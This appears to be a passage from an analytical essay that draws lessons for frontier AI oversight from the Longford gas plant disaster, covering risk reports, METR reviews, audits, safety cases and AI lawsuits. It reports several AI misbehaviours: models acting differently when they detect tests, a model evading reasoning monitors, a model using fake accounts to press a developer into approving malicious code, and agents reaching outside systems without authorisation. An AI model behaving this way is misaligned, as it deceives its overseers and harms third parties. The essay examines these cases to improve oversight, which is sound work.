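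Unlike Esso, developers also look directly for catastrophic dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend), AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. Outside organisations also test for dangerous abilities. In June, the nonprofit METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

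But METR also said these tasks could not establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. A test of dangerous abilities is most reassuring when a model tries and fails. Once the model succeeds, the developer has to argue that it will not misuse the ability or that safeguards will prevent the misuse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity readers, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have already "saturated", meaning models now score too high for the tests to measure further progress.

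### When a model recognises a test

Tests of behaviour can also mislead because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but never in a test it detects. If it detects half its tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 5 per cent. If a later version detects 80 per cent of them, the measured rate falls to 2 per cent, although the model still misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks.

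The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), quotes from OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make OpenAI's workplace results harder to interpret. The improvement in those results may be real, but the score alone doesn't show how much of it comes from better behaviour.

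According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code during a safety test run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic and the Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were in a test. Repeating the same tests would not settle this, so researchers would need tests that the models cannot tell from real work, or evidence from real use.

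Training may also unintentionally produce something like Hopkins's "managing the measure". Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game tests of alignment.

### Errors that developers have disclosed

AI developers have process upsets too. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several errors that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For example, the company had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production training run, and had once left unrestricted AI agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Leaving an agent unmonitored is a failure of control even if the agent does nothing wrong, just as the ice on the pipes was a warning although nothing broke.

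Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how the gap made the company's risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons worse in retrospect. Counting actual attacks would have been a poor way to find the gap, since a filter can be missing for months before anyone exploits its absence.

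These disclosures are useful because each identifies a safeguard to repair. Their number is harder to interpret. A developer that reports many errors may be careless, or it may be searching for them more thoroughly than its competitors. A target for reducing the number would encourage staff to report less.

The errors are hard to find even for a company that looks for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. These were more serious than process upsets because they affected outsiders. In each case Claude was running in a cybersecurity test and had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

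Anthropic found three of the cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth case, from January. The company discovered this mistake in August because it was gathering material to share with METR, an outside organization. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no further cases as serious. The second search provides much stronger evidence than the first, but only about one kind of failure.

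### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own assessments of risk, which makes its work the closest counterpart to the 1998 audit. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk had been low as of July. This was only their best guess, based mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training.

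They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was a better audit than Exxon's by Hopkins's rule, because the reviewers delivered bad news even though they accepted the report's conclusion. But their main reason for accepting it will weaken as models become more capable. Gas Plant 1 was in a similar position when it survived the August upset by luck. METR also called the review "relatively lightweight". It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers were unlikely to find an upset that the company had missed.

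METR's other reviews of Anthropic follow the same pattern. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models in summer 2025 as very low. METR and an internal team both endorsed that rating but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but added that they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

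METR may have kept agreeing because the risk was low. In May it cited its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. But the lack of a catastrophe since then is weak evidence that these judgements were right, for the same reason that five years without a disaster are weak evidence that a gas plant is safe.

### Access, redactions and compulsory audits

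Outside assessors have gained more access since October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

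| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| METR inside Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; can require redactions |
| Assessors at OpenAI | A scope agreed with each organisation | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

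METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

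Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. The last problem is the most serious because it gives METR a reason to be gentle, though its published criticisms suggest that it has not been very gentle so far. Power over a company is also not enough to make an audit effective. Exxon owned Esso, and its auditors still missed the important problems at Longford.

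From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year. It is the first US state to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A developer will no longer be able to avoid audits by withdrawing its cooperation, but somebody still has to decide what the auditors should check.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance and places the best practice as of January 2026 at the lowest. It recommends the next level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors would have more access to private information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to achieve that. The paper also recommends that auditors set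 their own criteria and protect those criteria from gaming.

Cotra worries that auditing is being planned before the science can support it, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Without such methods, an auditor may end up checking only whether a developer followed its own written policy, which seems to be roughly what went wrong at Longford in 1998. One way to avoid this is to start from a particular event, such as a recent error in the developer's internal records, then find out who learned of it and when, and check whether anyone fixed the cause.

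## Denial, bad news and outside pressure

Investigators who trace a warning through a company often find that somebody knew about it and did nothing. Hopkins studied this problem most closely at two Australian coal mines: Moura, where gas exploded in 1994, and Gretley, where water burst into the mine in 1996.

### Denial at two coal mines

*A culture of denial* (Hopkins, 2000) found similar causes behind two mine disasters that looked quite different. Managers at both mines shared a set of beliefs, which Hopkins called a culture of denial, that led them to discount the possibility of disaster and dismiss the signs of danger.

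In *Counteracting the Cultural Causes of Disaster*, Hopkins distinguishes two habits of thought at Moura. One was a hierarchy of knowledge, in which people trusted their own experience and discounted what others reported. The other was a culture of denial, an elaborate set of beliefs that "it couldn't happen here". A manager with only the first habit might take a danger seriously after seeing it in person, but a manager in denial could still explain it away. The authorities responded by requiring mines to run specific hazard management systems, which forced companies to attend to warnings regardless of what their managers believed.

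Hopkins's book on Longford compares the accident with the Moura mine disaster and counts a failure to heed warning signs among Longford's causes. But the term "culture of denial" comes from the mine studies, and does not appear in Hopkins's AcciMap paper on Longford or in the detailed summary of the book in *Safety and accident analysis*. By 2005 Hopkins was applying the term to organisations in general, in the film *Creating a mindful organisation*.

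### What Esso knew and what it denied

Hopkins uses "culture of denial" to describe a company where people see signs of danger and explain them away. The term does not cover a company that fails to act because nobody there knows about the danger, or one that denies responsibility after an accident.

The evidence that Esso did not know of the problem is strong. Nobody at its criminal trial presented evidence that it had known and failed to act, and Hopkins writes in *A Corporate Dilemma* that Esso "was caught quite unawares".

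The evidence that people explained warnings away is weaker. Hopkins attributes the failure to report the August upset simply to the lack of any bad outcome. Treating a lucky escape as proof of safety is close to denial, but Hopkins doesn't describe any manager who heard about the ice on the pipes and dismissed it, the way managers at the mines dismissed warnings. Esso's repeated postponement of the HAZOP is a better example, because managers had accepted that Gas Plant 1 needed the study but evidently did not think it urgent.

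Hopkins also accused Esso of ignoring other companies' disasters. In 1988 a fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, and gas from connected platforms fed the flames. The pipes between Longford's three gas plants created the same hazard. *Esso failed to learn from previous disasters* (Gale, 1999) reports that Hopkins told the Royal Commission that lessons from Piper Alpha could have prevented an accident on Esso's Tuna platform ten months later. Esso's spokesman, Ron Webb, replied that the recommendations from Piper Alpha came out about two years after the fire. Webb had a good point about Tuna, but the recommendations were about eight years old by the time of the Longford explosion.

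After the explosion, Esso denied responsibility, blamed the operators and pleaded not guilty to every charge. The Supreme Court of Victoria found it guilty on 11 of them in June 2001, according to OGJ's *Australian court convicts Esso for Longford gas plant explosion* (2001). Esso's denials are poor evidence of what its managers believed before the explosion, because a company facing prosecution has reasons to deny fault whether or not it believes it is at fault. Longford was mainly a case of ignorance rather than denial, because Esso had failed to look for the hazard.

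### Safety culture and bad news

Companies that talk about safety culture often mean the attitudes of their workers. Hopkins applied the term to management instead, arguing that if culture is the key to safety, the root cause at Longford was "a deficiency in the safety culture of management". That claim is conditional, and he later grew wary of the idea of safety culture itself. Hopkins (2018) complains that people widely misunderstand and misuse the term. He told the trade publication Safety Solutions that an industry of consultants sells cultural change because most of them cannot change how a company is organised.

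In *A Corporate Dilemma*, Hopkins favours the psychologist James Reason's definition of a safety culture as a set of practices, above all reporting and learning. The example is the airline Qantas, where five people worked full-time analysing staff reports. They replied to the employees who had sent the reports and worked out repairs with local managers instead of just forwarding the information. Employees kept reporting because they could see that their reports led to action.

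An audit for the state's safety regulator, some time after the explosion, found that Esso's employees had no faith in the safety management system because it seemed designed to protect the company from liability. Some did not trust senior managers enough to pass information to them. A former employee said that Esso had advised staff not to put anything in an email that someone might later use against the company. These accounts date from after the accident, when relations were bad, so they may exaggerate the distrust that existed before it.

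Bad news can also disappear without anyone meaning to hide it. Outside the Commission in 1999, Hopkins told reporters that an Esso manager's summary of a major audit had amounted to "everything's OK at Longford". He said that people dislike passing on bad news, and that it gets cut as each level summarises what came from below. He made the same complaint to IChemE in 2018, adding that "no news is bad news" and that very few leaders ask for the disturbing details.

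Leaders' questions help only if they are about the right hazards. Senior managers from BP and the rig's owner visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig hours before it exploded in 2010. According to an abstract in Future Media Training's *Professor Andrew Hopkins' Working Papers*, Hopkins argues that the managers meant well but concentrated on slips, trips and falls.

Hopkins gave IChemE two more warning signs that an outsider can check. One is how easily a site can get an exemption from the company's technical standards. The other is whether safety specialists report to the chief executive or to a lower-level manager, and whether they can make decisions or only advise.

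### The argument about guilty knowledge

Some companies deliberately avoid bad news because they fear "guilty knowledge", meaning information about a hazard that could increase their liability if they fail to act on it. In *A Corporate Dilemma*, Hopkins argues that this fear is largely misplaced in Australia.

Avoiding bad news about safety makes accidents more likely. Employees stop reporting problems. Auditors describe defects as "challenges" or "improvement opportunities", which makes them sound less urgent. Companies keep frank reports from the employees who supplied the information, which makes those employees less willing to help again.

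The second step is that ignorance gave Esso no legal protection. Hopkins goes through the three kinds of court action that followed the explosion:

| Action | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | Fine of A$2 million | Failure to do what was reasonably practicable for safety |
| Claims by 51 workers and relatives | About A$4.2 million, by Hopkins's estimate | How much harm each person suffered |
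| Claims by businesses, about A$500 million | Largely unsuccessful | No general duty to protect gas users from purely financial loss |

Esso received the maximum fine on two counts, failing to identify hazards adequately and failing to instruct employees about risks. Its ignorance was "almost the essence of the offence".

Secrecy and blame made Esso's position worse. Its lawyers formally ran its investigation of the accident so that the company could claim legal privilege over the findings. The Victorian government had already passed a law to override such claims. Esso challenged the law in the Federal Court and then the High Court, and lost. Meanwhile, the coroner seized a draft by Exxon's investigators just before they left the country. The draft listed the missing HAZOP as a contributing factor.

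Esso also blamed an operator. Unions went on strike, and the state premier called the company's submission "stupid". The operator left the plant and his marriage broke up. A judge later found that he had acted "properly, responsibly and indeed bravely", and awarded each of his two children A$100,000 for the harm Esso's treatment of their father had caused them. The Irish Examiner's *ESSO fined £70K after blast kills two* reports that, at the sentencing, the judge criticised Esso's "lamentable failure to accept responsibility". A guilty plea and an expression of remorse would normally have reduced the fine.

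The accident cost Esso far more than its liability did. The company lost A$200 million in sales, spent A$100 million restoring the gas flow and had to begin an A$350 million programme to reduce risks at the site. Hopkins concludes that a company saves more by preventing accidents than by limiting its liability for them.

The second step is sound but limited, because the case of a company that didn't know about a hazard can't show what would have happened to one that did. The third is weaker than Hopkins suggests. He says that the privilege claim failed, but he also reports that, because of the delay, the Commission never got the details of Esso's investigation.

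The last step depends on how much openness reduces the risk of an accident. If an accident has probability p and would cost a company A in direct losses and L in liability, its expected cost is p × (A + L). For Esso, A was about A$650 million. Energy News Bulletin's *Longford costs Esso $32 million in compo* reports that businesses received A$32 million for property damage. Adding the fine and the payments to individuals brings L to about A$38 million. If openness had doubled L, Esso would have broken even if it also reduced p by just over 5 per cent. If openness had multiplied L by ten, it would have needed to reduce p by about a third.

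Esso's liability was low partly because the businesses lost their A$500 million claim. Before that ruling, a cautious lawyer at Esso had good reason to worry about liability.

Hopkins limits his conclusion to Australia and says that companies in the United States have more to fear. Under American workplace law, the highest penalties apply only to "willful" violations, and evidence that a company ignored a warning makes a finding of willfulness more likely. Workers there may also sue for punitive damages, which can run to many millions of dollars. Most leading AI developers are American, so they can't simply rely on his reassurance.

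### Regulation as a counterweight

In the AcciMap paper, Hopkins argues that market pressure on companies to cut costs is inevitable, so safety depends on governments countering it through regulation. He cites research on the North Sea oil industry, which spent more on safety after Piper Alpha and then less once a cost-cutting campaign began.

At Longford the law largely left companies to regulate themselves. Stricter rules applied to the offshore fields that supplied the plant and the pipelines that carried its gas away. Operators there had to produce a safety case, a documented argument that they had identified and controlled their major hazards. Hopkins claims that the same requirement at Longford would almost certainly have led to a HAZOP of Gas Plant 1 and so prevented the accident. His claim assumes a demanding regulator, because a weak one might have accepted Esso's 1994 risk assessment,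 which missed the hazard.

Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining "Safety Case"*, makes much the same point about regulators. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, crashed in Afghanistan in 2006 although the air force had prepared a safety case for it. The document missed the hazards that caused the crash, and the air force approved it internally without independent challenge. Hopkins concludes that a safety case regime needs five things:

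- a systematic way to identify and control hazards
- involvement of the workforce
- a case that the regulator can reject
- a competent, independent and well-funded regulator
- a general duty on the operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The last of these stops a company from defending itself with a plainly inadequate hazard study. Courts usually take it to require any effective precaution unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk.

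Victoria adopted a safety case regime after the Royal Commission recommended it. The rules took effect on 1 July 2000, and about 50 existing sites had licences by the end of June 2003 (Cooke, Sinclair and Sheers, *Post Licensing Oversight and Inspection of Major Hazard Facilities*, 2004). Operators must revise and resubmit the safety case to renew a licence, and the regulator reassesses each licence at least every five years (WorkSafe Victoria, *Renewal of a major hazard facility licence*). Hopkins told IChemE that the regime was the most important change after Longford, and that it worked better in Victoria than in other states because it was better funded.

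Nobody has proved that safety cases prevent disasters. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson defends them but concedes that rigorous evidence is lacking, because major accidents are rare and many other things affect them.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to advanced AI. Before a major decision such as releasing a system, a developer would argue that it is safe enough for a particular use. An independent reviewer would examine the argument, and a board or regulator would then decide. The Nimrod case shows the danger of leaving out the reviewer. Hopkins also says regulators must be able to talk as equals to a company's own risk managers, which means paying regulators much more than usual. That would be expensive in AI, where companies compete for the same experts.

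### Open warnings and particular ones

People at AI companies often say in public that their technology could be catastrophic, which is nearly the opposite of saying "it couldn't happen here". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

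Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Anthropic's staff largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and adds that Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

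David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left in the autumn and made a different complaint. He wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He also objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing products and then fixing the problems that appear. He wrote that this trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

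Neither resignation proves that there is a culture of denial. Coxon describes people who accept the danger and have a reason to continue anyway, which is closer to Hopkins's account of market pressure. Robinson's criticism comes closer to describing denial, because a company that relies on fixing problems afterwards must assume they will be small enough to fix. But a company that looks for its failures and responds to them is also doing part of what Reason means by a learning culture. Both accounts come from people who left, though Hubinger's agreement gives Coxon's more weight.

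People can be open about danger in general and still neglect a particular warning. Hopkins found something similar at Grosvenor, an Australian coal mine that exploded in 2020. Its senior managers said safety was "just not negotiable", according to SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Grosvenor Fire Case Study*. Yet the mine repeatedly produced coal faster than its drainage system could remove the methane. The managers apparently meant what they said, but their general commitment to safety did not lead anyone to compare the two rates.

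An AI executive can likewise believe that some future system might kill everyone and still treat an alarming result from a current model as a flaw in the test. A large, distant danger may even make a small, present one seem unimportant. Whether this is happening can be checked by looking at particular decisions: which warnings reached the people who approve releases, how often they granted exceptions to the company's own safety rules, and whether a warning ever delayed a launch. Hopkins's questions about exemptions and reporting lines apply here almost unchanged.

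*Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (Manheim, 2023) gives reasons why such a culture is hard to build in AI: people disagree about which risks matter most, the industry lacks standard safety practices, and changing any culture is difficult. The disagreement makes reporting especially hard. Once somebody has explained brittle fracture, every operator can agree that ice on a normally hot pipe is worth reporting, but AI researchers may not agree that a model's odd behaviour in a test is a warning.

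### Lawsuits and reporting laws

Lawsuits could give AI developers the same fear of guilty knowledge that Hopkins describes. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

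An internal message warning of a danger could be valuable evidence in a case about whether a company misrepresented its product. That gives the company a reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage such messages. Hopkins's financial argument for openness is weaker for AI developers than it was for Esso, which lost its own plant and sales. If an AI system harms mainly outsiders, the developer's direct losses may be small and liability may be most of what it pays. In the earlier calculation, if Esso's direct losses had been A$50 million instead of A$650 million, openness that doubled its liability would have had to reduce the risk by 30 per cent to pay for itself.

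Laws that require reports can offset this by penalising silence too. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the rules in two states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will require developers with annual revenue above US$500 million to publish frameworks and report such incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to US$1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

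Neither state makes a developer wait for a regulator to accept its safety argument before releasing a model, so these laws are much weaker than the regime Victoria adopted. They may also not cover early warnings like the August upset at Longford, depending on how regulators interpret "critical". Whistleblower protection would help employees who, like some of Esso's, do not trust their managers with bad news, but it cannot help when nobody recognises the warning, as happened with the ice on the pipes.
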